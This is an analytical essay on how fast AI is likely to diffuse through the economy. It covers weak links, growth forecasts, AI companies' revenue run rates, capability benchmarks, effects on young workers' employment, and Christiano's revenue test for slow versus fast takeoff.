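Finally, some organisations face little pressure to change. A planning office can ignore a cheaper way of working without losing customers to competitors, as a shop might. Cowen notes that much of the American economy is made up of government bodies and sectors that depend on public money. He doesn't expect them to adopt AI quickly or use it well, and gives a university's Faculty Senate as an example. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations and laws to take a long time to adapt, which is the last of their four stages.

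These barriers could fall sooner than the physical ones. A legislature can change a liability rule in a month if enough voters want it to, while rebuilding every factory would take much longer. Barriers also vary between countries, so a country that adopts AI early may put pressure on the others to follow.

### Weak links

Even if nothing delays adoption, the tasks that AI can't do, which economists call weak links, may limit total output. Cowen compares them to the worst defender on a basketball team, whose opponent can keep taking open shots however good the other four defenders are.

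Suppose that making one unit of anything takes ten hours of work, and that the different tasks are always needed in the same proportions. AI takes over two of the ten hours at no cost. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each unit needs only eight hours of human work, so the same workforce makes 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times as much. In general, as in Davidson's model when AI keeps pace with people, if AI does a share s of the labour:

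output after automation ÷ output before = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

Output doubles if AI does half of the work and rises tenfold if it does 90 percent. Going from 90 to 95 percent doubles output again, so the tasks automated last matter most.

The result changes if people can make up for less of one task with more of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.3 and one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use about 0.3 percent more of it relative to the other. The fixed proportions in the example correspond to σ = 0. When σ is below 1 and labour is the only input:

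- if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))
- if they find no other work, it rises by a factor of (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of work AI does free | σ = 0, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers find no other work | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
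| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.7 times | 27 times | 100 times |

Setting σ to two thirds in the first formula gives Davidson's limit, the cube of 1 ÷ (1 − s). If σ were 1 or more, making a single task free would allow infinite output, which is implausible in a real economy.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the second formula, with s as a share of GDP, because their model economy includes machines as well as workers. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. They calculate that infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3. They estimate that cognitive work is about a third of GDP, and making all of it infinitely productive would raise GDP by a little under a fifth if σ is 0.3.

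The second figure seems very low, partly because the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the displaced office workers contribute nothing elsewhere. The figure is also very sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.75, GDP would more than triple. The case for small gains therefore depends on the value of σ, and published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

A weak link can limit a very capable company too. In early 2026, some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code themselves, yet Amodei guessed that coding models sped up the company's work by only 15 to 20 percent overall, up from about 5 percent six months earlier.

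Weak links don't delay harm in the same way. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to a single link, such as the financial system, can be very costly.

### Baumol's cost disease

When a task becomes cheap, people also spend less of their money on it. Suppose households spend half their money on written reports and half on care for the elderly. If reports become ten times cheaper and households buy twice as many, spending on reports falls to a fifth of what it was, and reports make up only a sixth of all spending. A 10 percent increase in reports would then add less than 2 percent to total output, compared with about 5 percent before.

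Under Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, the sectors that improve fastest become a smaller part of the economy, and growth increasingly depends on the slow ones. Something like this has already happened with computing. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it has since 1870. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* contains a model in which growth stays steady even when automation is nearly complete, because of the few tasks that remain.

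Jones and Tonetti find that automation also raises productivity slowly because a firm usually switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine improves at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the worker would have. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have missed 87 percent of the later growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used.

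They call their measurement of past automation "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year. With a lower value of σ, the 87 percent falls to 57 percent. AI also may not follow the old pattern, since a model that suddenly becomes reliable enough to use could already be far cheaper than the worker.

In a draft they describe as preliminary, Jones and Tonetti project growth under two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only about 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. The second scenario starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so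 its dates are not a forecast.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, replies that the human weak links won't last. Jones has suggested that people will spend several more decades doing jobs such as calming a patient with dementia, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten. The blogger expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Energy and other physical inputs would then be the weak links.

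If the robots arrive on time, σ between human tasks matters much less. But the blogger's case relies on AI's progress in cognitive tasks carrying over to physical ones. He also describes robot hardware as ordinary engineering. That may be true of designing one good robot, but we can't infer much from it about how long it takes to manufacture and install hundreds of millions of them.

### Patel's objection

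Patel suspects that people talk about slow diffusion to excuse models that aren't good enough. "Diffusion is cope", he told Amodei. Hiring people is slow and risky, yet the world pays them more than $50 trillion a year in wages. An AI system should be easier to take on because it can read all of a company's messages in minutes, its copies can share what they know, and a firm that has tested one copy knows what to expect from the next. If companies still prefer people, Patel argues, the models must lack something important.

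This is a good argument about his own transcripts. He knows the technology well and needs no legal department's approval, so he most likely still hires people because the models can't do the whole job. The argument is weaker for a hospital or a bank. These organisations are used to hiring people, and their contracts, licences, management and insurance all assume a human worker. A nurse may take months to train, but the hospital already has an established role for nurses.

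Amodei agrees that current models fall short of AGI. He says everyone in Washington would know if there were "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for very powerful AI. He also says that models' inability to operate a computer reliably delays their use. Their scores on a test of this ability had risen from about 15 percent to 65 to 70 percent in a little over a year.

But he also thinks diffusion takes time, even if it is much faster than for any earlier technology. He describes two fast exponentials, one in what models can do and a slightly later one in how widely people use them. He calls the whole process a "soft takeoff" made of smooth but rather steep curves.

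If limits in the models' ability are slowing adoption, experts who work for themselves should find AI disappointing too. If organisations are slowing it, these experts should use AI heavily while large firms lag behind. Coding fits the second pattern and Patel's transcripts fit the first, so the main obstacle probably differs from task to task.

AI can also help with its own adoption. A model can rewrite an old program that prevents a company from using AI, or draft the training manual for staff. Amodei adds that someone still has to tell the model to do these things, which takes time. Suppose a company needs twelve months to adopt AI, six for technical work and six for approvals and training. If AI does all the technical work instantly, adoption still takes six months, so weak links limit adoption just as they limit production.

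### Growth forecasts

Disagreement about diffusion leads to very different forecasts of economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think its capabilities have already begun to explode. Yet they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They report that Amodei has said AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth.

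Moll and Imas advise asking first how rich we expect to be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate.

| Growth rate | Who mentions it | Size of economy after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Roughly the current trend | 1.3 times |
| 2.5% | Cowen's guess, added to that trend | 1.4 times |
| 4–5% | Moll and Imas | 1.8–2.1 times |
| 10–15% | Amodei | 4.2–8.1 times |

Doubling our income in 15 years would take growth of about 4.7 percent a year, which doesn't sound like a pessimistic forecast. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) quotes an older prediction that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent over ten years. That is a lot of money, but it adds only about 0.7 percentage points to growth each year.

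Moll and Imas think double-digit growth requires five conditions. AI must automate work quickly across the whole economy, and people must keep spending heavily on the things it automates. There must be customers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value, and AI must automate research so well that technology advances explosively.

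If each of the five conditions had a 60 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 8 percent. The true figure would be higher because they aren't independent. AI that could automate research would probably be good at automating other work too.

Moll and Imas refer to a bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 14 percent, so the bet tests the most dramatic forecasts but not their own baseline.

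In the same month, Anthropic's research institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which describes three scenarios but gives none of them a probability. Jones also worked with Tonetti on the weak links paper.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
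| Productivity where they use it | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Amodei's range matches only the extreme scenario, and Moll and Imas's baseline is a little below the substantial one. The scenarios also let us separate ability from use. As a rough approximation, the gain in total factor productivity is:

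labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × how often people use AI × gain per use

The gain per use here is a natural logarithm, so multiplying productivity by 2.2 counts as a gain of about 0.8. In the extreme scenario, the total gain is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14 percent. If the models were just as good but people used them as rarely as in the modest scenario, the total gain would be about 5 percent. On these assumptions, slow adoption alone would remove about two thirds of the gain.

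In the extreme scenario, nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030 because displaced workers can't quickly change occupations, for example from software engineer to electrician. How easily firms can invest matters even more than how easily workers can move. GDP is 43 percent higher than without AI if firms can expand their capital freely, but only 21 percent higher if capital is hard to expand.

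Korinek and colleagues leave out robots and some of the ways AI could speed up research, and therefore stop at 2030. Their model can't produce a research-driven explosion, so its results are not evidence against one.

### Explosive growth

Explosive growth usually means about ten times the normal rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as a year in which world output is more than 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year, so recovery from a disaster doesn't count. The paper reviews three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. All three arguments in favor assume AI that can flexibly replace human workers.

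The first is that AI would let the economy build its own workforce. At present, machines can multiply quickly but people can't. If AI could replace people, output could pay for more machines and AI workers, which would produce more output. Some of that output would also pay for research, making everything more productive. If 1 percent more machines and AI workers raises output by β percent, and 1 percent more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 percent, growth keeps accelerating when:

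β + 0.32 > 1

So β needs to be above only 0.68. The figure of 0.32 already allows for the fact that ideas get harder to find.

The second argument does not depend on technological progress. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware for an AI worker would cost about $15,000 if AI software were as efficient as the human brain. At that cost, their model predicts growth above 30 percent a year if the economy saves and invests at least a fifth of its output, as many Western countries have done. In the model, growth falls only slightly if investments take a few years to become productive. Explosive growth would therefore not require the last of Moll and Imas's five conditions.

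But the result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If its hardware cost $150,000, the economy in this model would have to save its entire output to grow that fast. Forethought expects the first AI systems that can do all AI research to run far less efficiently than people do, so explosive growth by this route might not happen until hardware gets cheaper or software improves.

The third argument is that growth depends on how quickly automation happens. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions and workers can move to the tasks that remain, automating 30 percent of work raises output about 1.43 times. That adds 1.8 percentage points to annual growth if it happens over 20 years, but about 20 points if it happens over two. A modest amount of automation can therefore cause very fast growth, though only for a short time. In a simulation in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth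 may exceed 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated, but exceeding 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

Of the objections to rapid growth, Erdil and Besiroglu take most seriously regulation and the limited supply of inputs such as land and energy, which people can't increase quickly. They doubt that regulation would stop growth for long, because governments everywhere would have to cooperate while AI kept getting cheaper and more profitable. They also complain that many objections lack numbers. Land is scarce, for instance, but this might limit growth only after output had risen a hundredfold.

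They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by the end of the century. Moll and Imas make no claims about 2080 or 2100, so the two views are compatible. An economy could grow at 4 or 5 percent for 15 years while people were still the weak links, then grow much faster once AI and robots had replaced most of them.

### When slow use slows the models

Slow adoption can also reduce the computing power available for better models. Data centres take a year or two to build, so a developer has to guess its future revenue before ordering one. Amodei told Patel that very powerful AI might exist within one to three years, but that trillions of dollars in revenue could follow one, two or perhaps five years later.

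If Anthropic's annualised revenue kept growing roughly tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But Amodei said that if the company bought enough computing power to support $1 trillion in revenue and took in only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He therefore buys less computing power than his own technical forecasts would justify.

This kind of caution keeps model improvement and deployment closer together than they would otherwise be. The caution would matter less if AI could improve its own software without extra chips, or if investors were willing to cover several years of losses.

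## What do the figures show so far?

In the autumn of 2026, the best AI models were improving about as fast as they had been since 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic together were selling AI at a rate of about $130 billion a year. Most American firms still did not use AI, and its effect on total output was too small to stand out in national statistics.

Epoch AI and METR measure what the models can do. The sales figures come from the companies or from people who have seen their accounts. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, and the consultancy McKinsey asks companies whether they are scaling up agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. At Stanford, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compare employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI with employment among their peers.

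| Series | Earlier value | Newest value | Quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best model | 150 (August 2025) | 167 (September 2026) | Outside research group |
| METR time horizon, best model | 3.6 hours (August 2025) | At least 16 hours (March 2026) | Outside testers, at the limit of their tasks |
| Anthropic's run rate | About $9 billion (end of 2025) | $81 billion (31 October 2026) | Self-reported, unaudited |
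| OpenAI's run rate | About $50 billion (end of September 2026) | $50 billion (end of November 2026) | Unnamed sources, unaudited |
| US firms using AI | 18% (late 2025) | 22% (summer 2026) | Official survey, firms' own answers |
| Large companies scaling up agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) | McKinsey survey, companies' own answers |
| Employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs | 13% (2025) | 19% (August 2026) | Academic study, cause disputed |

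The rows' growth rates can't be compared because the scales are too different. The zero on Epoch's index is arbitrary, so the 17-point rise from 150 to 167 is meaningful but the percentage increase is not. If Epoch added 100 points to every score, the same rise would be from 250 to 267, and the increase would fall from 11 percent to 7 percent without any change in the models.

A time horizon does have a real zero, so it makes sense to say that it has doubled. Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, while recent estimates have METR's time horizon doubling roughly every four months, or growing eightfold a year. Each doubling therefore goes with about five points on the index. The index plots as a straight line and the time horizon as an exponential curve, but both may describe the same improvement.

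When prices fall, revenue can understate how quickly AI use is growing. The share of firms using AI can't grow tenfold from 22 percent, because it can't pass 100 percent. The ratio of firms that use AI to firms that don't has no such limit, and it rose from 0.22 to 0.28 in eight months. If it keeps rising at the same percentage rate, half of American firms will be using AI around the end of 2029.

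### Models that outgrow their tests

On Epoch's index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 142 in December 2024. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. The change came around the time developers began training models to reason at length, and the pace has been steady since. At 14 points a year, GPT-6 Astra would have scored about 15 points higher than GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier. It scored 17 points higher.

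METR's measure has run into trouble. To find a time horizon, METR gives a model many tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person needs for it, and fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = b × log₂(time horizon ÷ length of task)

When a task is exactly as long as the time horizon, the model succeeds half the time and the log-odds are zero. The constant b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

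GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR reported only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks.

Suppose a model completes 60 percent of 16-hour tasks, the longest METR has. Its time horizon, the task length at which success falls to 50 percent, then lies beyond the data. The estimate depends on b, the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles. The time horizon is 28 hours if b is 0.5 and 49 hours if b is 0.25. METR can estimate b from shorter tasks, but week-long tasks may not follow the same pattern. Testing this is expensive because it requires paying skilled people to spend a week on each task.

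Ordinary errors in measuring time horizons matter less than the shortage of long tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. That is about a third of a doubling, or less than six weeks of progress at the recent pace. The shortage of long tasks is worse because it hides any acceleration. Since the spring of 2026, it has been impossible to tell from time horizons whether progress is still on trend, which is the main question for anyone watching for a fast takeoff.

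### What a run rate measures

According to an unnamed source cited by Reuters Breakingviews and quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription income. A company with $3 billion in usage-based sales over 28 days and $500 million a month from subscriptions would have a run rate of $45 billion. This method counts usage-based sales from a busy month after a launch 13 times.

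A fast-growing company's run rate is far above the revenue it has booked. Anthropic's prospectus gives revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.6 billion for 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The figures Amodei gave Patel for the same years were roughly two to two and a half times as high. Both sets can be right if Amodei was giving run rates. Another post by Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

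The size of the difference is about what one would expect. If revenue grows smoothly by a factor of G over a year, then:

run rate at the end of the year ÷ revenue booked during the year = G × ln G ÷ (G − 1)

For tenfold growth, the ratio of run rate to booked revenue is 2.6. Anthropic's actual ratios were about 2.4, 2.6 and 2.0. Comparing one company's run rate with another's booked revenue can therefore make companies with equal revenue appear to differ by a factor of two or more.

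### The slowdown in sales

Anthropic's revenue run rate passed $30 billion in April 2026 and $47 billion in May. It reached $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion in a month, according to *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, a Reuters report published by Prothom Alo. Booked revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

Growth has nevertheless slowed. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. A year of growth at the second-quarter rate would multiply revenue by about 35, compared with less than five at the third-quarter rate. If Anthropic kept growing at the slower rate, its run rate would be about $490 billion at the end of 2027, roughly half the $1 trillion that Amodei had sketched for that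 date.

Part of the slowdown comes from price cuts. Anthropic says discounts and lower prices on new models reduced the increase in revenue between the two quarters by about $600 million. If customers had bought just as much at the old prices, revenue would have grown a little over 50 percent, still much slower than before.

Anthropic has committed itself to further growth. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 under leases and purchase agreements, nearly all for computing. This sum is almost exactly its run rate at the start of the period.

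OpenAI's figures are less certain because it doesn't publish accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* cites a person familiar with the matter who put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. That would be nearly 50 percent more than the previous quarter and nearly three times the figure a year earlier. The same report cautions that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently.

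OpenAI's growth then stopped, at least for a while. Its run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook, according to unnamed sources in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Sales had surged after the launch of GPT-6 in September, and the sources blame the later stall on a lacklustre new model, GPT-6.2. Forlini (2026) makes the same connection in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. If the sources are right, customers' spending still depends heavily on whether the latest model is better than the one before, though two months is a short period.

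The November figure also conflicts with an earlier one. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, also citing unnamed sources. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter is $40 billion a year, so for Mills's figure to be right, sales in the last weeks of September would have had to run about 75 percent above the quarter's average. The lower figure is easier to reconcile with the accounts, unless the higher one included contracts for services that customers hadn't yet used.

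Anthropic's $81 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion make a combined run rate of $131 billion, though the two figures are dated a month apart. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to World Bank figures in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The combined run rate is about 0.11 percent of that.

Their combined quarterly revenue grew more than fivefold in a year. In Christiano's simple model, takeoff is fast if AI output grows more than about threefold a year. But that threshold applies to the years when AI output is catching up with human output, and their revenue would have to grow another 900-fold to equal the present world economy. That would take about six years if revenue tripled every year.

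### Revenue and actual use

Revenue is also an imperfect guide to how far AI has spread, because some of it circulates within the technology industry. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). Anthropic's filing doesn't name them, but Reuters describes Meta, which trains its own models, as one of Anthropic's largest customers. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint, these probably include other AI laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers. Such sales fund the next model, but they don't mean that AI has spread to industries such as health care or construction.

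But most ChatGPT users pay nothing. OpenAI told investors that it had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than a billion bring in little or no revenue beyond advertising.

Surveys of firms avoid these problems but have others. The Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. The old question covered AI used in producing goods or services, and the new one covers any business function, so a bakery that uses a chatbot only for its accounts may have switched from "no" to "yes" without changing anything. The rise from 18 to 22 percent in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) is a fair comparison because it uses the new question throughout. But it covers only eight months,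 and it can't be joined to the older series to see whether adoption has sped up.

The survey also counts every firm once, whatever its size, which helps explain why its figure is so much lower than McKinsey's. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, against 27 percent a year earlier. Big companies have more staff to experiment and more repetitive work to hand over. Anthropic's customer data also suggests that large customers are adopting AI quickly. By September 2026, 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, compared with more than 1,500 at the end of 2025.

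McKinsey found that only 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit in 2026, roughly the same share as a year earlier, even though the use of agents had spread. This doesn't prove that the money is wasted, because a company that is still paying to reorganise its work could be in the low part of the productivity J-curve.

### Young workers

Any effect on employment should appear first in the jobs that AI does best and among people firms have not yet hired, because leaving a junior post empty is easier than dismissing an experienced employee. The Federal Reserve's contacts have told it that even modest use of AI would let them skip a class of recruits, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*.

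The Stanford researchers use payroll records to look for such an effect. They group occupations by how much of the work AI can do, then track how many people aged 22 to 25 work in each group. Transformer cites their 2025 figure, a 13 percent decline in the early-career jobs most exposed to AI. In their August 2026 update, employment in these jobs was 19 percent below that of peers.

The 19 percent gap measures how far employment in the exposed group is behind the other group, so it can be larger than the share of jobs the exposed group lost. If each group starts with 100 workers, and the exposed group shrinks to 90 while the other grows to 111, the gap is 19 percent but the exposed group has lost only ten jobs. The gap may also reflect a change of career rather than unemployment, if young people who would have become programmers found other work.

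Sceptics point out that technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI, so a downturn in the technology industry could look like an effect of AI. The researchers partly answer this objection by comparing workers within the same firm, since a bad year for the firm should affect its exposed and unexposed staff alike. The comparison can't rule out that firms cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI. But the effects of pandemic hiring should fade with time, and the gap has apparently grown, so this explanation is less convincing in 2026 than it was a year earlier.

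The results of the 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, don't suggest a collapse in employment. Amodei predicted in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, while Goldman Sachs expected a rise of about half a percentage point as workers adjusted. American unemployment was below 5 percent in 2025. As Transformer notes, even Amodei's forecast implies a first phase with fewer entry-level jobs and partial automation, so a gap among young workers fits both predictions.

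National productivity figures can't be used to answer the question yet either. If customers gained three dollars of extra output for every dollar they paid OpenAI and Anthropic, the total would be about a third of one percent of world output, spread over several years, which is smaller than ordinary changes in the business cycle.

### Between more code and more software

Software is the best place to look for the missing output, because programmers adopted AI early and leave records of their work. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and found that their pull requests doubled. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a shared program, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged.

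Doubling the number of proposed code changes doesn't double the finished work if review capacity stays the same. If a team has one senior engineer who can review 10 pull requests a week, and AI raises the team's output from 10 a week to 20, then 80 will be waiting after eight weeks, unless the engineer reads them less carefully or lets an AI system do some of the reviewing. The number of pull requests written doubles in the first week, but customers see no difference. The new pull requests may also be smaller than the old ones, since a developer can easily split one large change into two.

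Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured software at three points: when developers write code, when they release a product, and when people download it. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

Much of the gain in coding activity doesn't carry through to releases. Activity rose to 2.8 times its old level and releases to 1.3 times, so there is now more than twice as much activity for each release. Some of the extra activity may be useful, if the new releases have more features or fewer faults. Some of it probably went into code that AI wrote quickly and somebody later threw away, or into projects that nobody finished. Testing, design and decisions about what to build also limit releases, and writing code faster doesn't necessarily speed them up. However, the 180 percent increase in activity is the top of a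 range, so comparing it with the 30 percent increase in releases may overstate the loss for a typical developer.

The gap between releases and downloads has a different cause, which is that people have limited time and attention. If 30 percent more products share the same number of downloads, each gets 23 percent fewer on average. A better coding model can't close this gap. That would take new customers, or products that people want more than the ones they already have. Download counts don't measure all of the benefit, though. A company that uses AI to build a program for its own warehouse never offers it for download, and a better version of an existing app may keep its users without attracting new ones.

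Anthropic's own figures show a similar contrast. The company says that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Revenue per employee rose less than fivefold in a year, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. The periods differ, and revenue depends on many things besides code, including how many chips the company can get. Still, the increase in code is not evidence of an equal increase in anything that customers pay for.

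These results fit the view that use of AI lags well behind its abilities. We would also expect them early in a slow takeoff, when AI speeds up some steps and people still do the rest. They would count against a slow takeoff only if the later steps stayed slow until the most powerful systems arrived.

### Christiano's revenue test

In 2023, Christiano proposed using AI revenue as evidence about takeoff long before world output could provide any. He argued that if takeoff is slow, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. They will earn less by then if takeoff is fast, but it is hard to say how much less. For that case he suggested a range from $10 million, roughly what a team of ten might earn, to $10 trillion. He spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold step has a one in six chance of containing the highest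 annual revenue before takeoff.

Every time actual revenue passes a step without a takeoff, it rules out part of the range:

share of the range ruled out = log₁₀(revenue ÷ $10 million) ÷ 6

odds in favour of slow takeoff = 1 ÷ (1 − share ruled out)

The second formula works because revenue was certain to get this far under the slow view, while under the fast view its chance of doing so was only the probability that remains. Christiano guessed that revenue from large, general deep-learning systems would be about $1 billion in 2023. That amount had already ruled out a third of the range and favoured slow takeoff by 1.5 to 1.

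Revenue has reached $131 billion, which rules out about 69 percent of the range and favors slow takeoff by about 3.2 to 1. Someone who gave slow takeoff a 50 percent chance beforehand should now give it about 76 percent, and someone who gave it 20 percent should now give it about 44 percent.

The doubts about OpenAI's accounts hardly affect this result. With the earlier figure of $70 billion for OpenAI, the odds are 3.3 to 1. With four times booked third-quarter revenue, they are about 3 to 1. Christiano thought cost might be a more reliable measure than revenue, because revenue changes when a company starts buying from another firm what it used to make itself. OpenAI and Anthropic together had operating costs of about $38 billion in the third quarter, or $154 billion a year, which again gives 3.3 to 1.

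He also said revenue looked on track to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not faster. Anthropic booked $4.6 billion in 2025, and OpenAI reportedly took in $13.1 billion, so their combined revenue passed his figure on time.

The choice of range matters much more than the accounts. Christiano offered to raise the upper end to $100 trillion to be more generous to the fast view, which lowers the odds to 2.4 to 1. One critic argued that the lower end was far too low, because anyone could have foreseen that AI short of AGI would earn more than $1 billion. The translation industry alone is supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s. Starting the range at $1 billion lowers the odds to 2.1 to 1, and making both changes lowers them to 1.7 to 1.

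The same critic, who expects a fast takeoff, also objected more fundamentally that the fast view never implied such a spread. He doesn't think language models are an early form of AGI. He thinks AGI will need a different kind of system, one that can keep working out new ideas and building on them without going astray, and that takeoff will be fast once someone knows how to build it. This view implies nothing about what language models will earn in the meantime. He compared the test to expecting to derive tritium's decay rate from the law of conservation of energy. The rate can't be derived from that law, so no measured rate can count against it.

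Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed is also a claim about earlier systems, because if AI that falls short of AGI transforms the world first, the takeoff is slow. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore believe that the effects of such systems will stop at some limit before that point. He accepted that someone could put this limit between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and that nothing so far would then count against them. But he asked what principle would let AI earn $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

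The critic answered that such AI might become about as important as the internet or the car and then level off. It would help skilled people without replacing them. Christiano thought it was more realistic for someone who expects a fast takeoff to argue that AGI may come so soon that other AI has no time to grow large.

Christiano is right that a forecast of fast takeoff has to predict limits on what earlier systems can do. But the 3 to 1 figure depends on a spread he chose for his opponents, and this opponent rejected it. The test is fair to people who once expected AI to have little economic effect before takeoff, and they should have changed their minds by now. It is very weak evidence against someone who always expected language models to become a big industry.

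The test also leaves out the possibility that AI levels off and no takeoff follows, which is compatible with revenue of $131 billion. Under these formulas, no amount of revenue before a takeoff could raise the odds of a fast one. Christiano accepts this as unavoidable. If one person expects an event at the end of the hour and another expects it at a random moment before then, each minute that passes without the event is evidence for the first person's view.

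For someone who puts the limit between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the evidence would start to accumulate once revenue passed $1 trillion and would reach 2 to 1 at about $3 trillion. If the two companies' combined revenue tripled every year, it would get there in a little under three years.

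## What would show that an application era had begun, and what could cause one?

Someone watching for the start of an application era could track how fast the best models are improving, how laboratories use their chips and staff, where firms' gains come from, and which models customers pay for. Rising revenue can't show that the era has begun, because revenue was also rising in late 2026, when models were still improving as fast as before.

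### Slower models and rising use

The clearest sign would be a lasting slowdown in the improvement of frontier models while AI use kept spreading. For example, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index might rise by less than 7 points a year (half its recent pace) for two years, while the share of American firms using AI kept rising.

A shorter slowdown would prove little because new models arrive at irregular intervals. If each adds five points and they normally come every four months, a single eight-month gap makes the pace appear to halve, even if the next model adds ten points and returns progress to its earlier trend.

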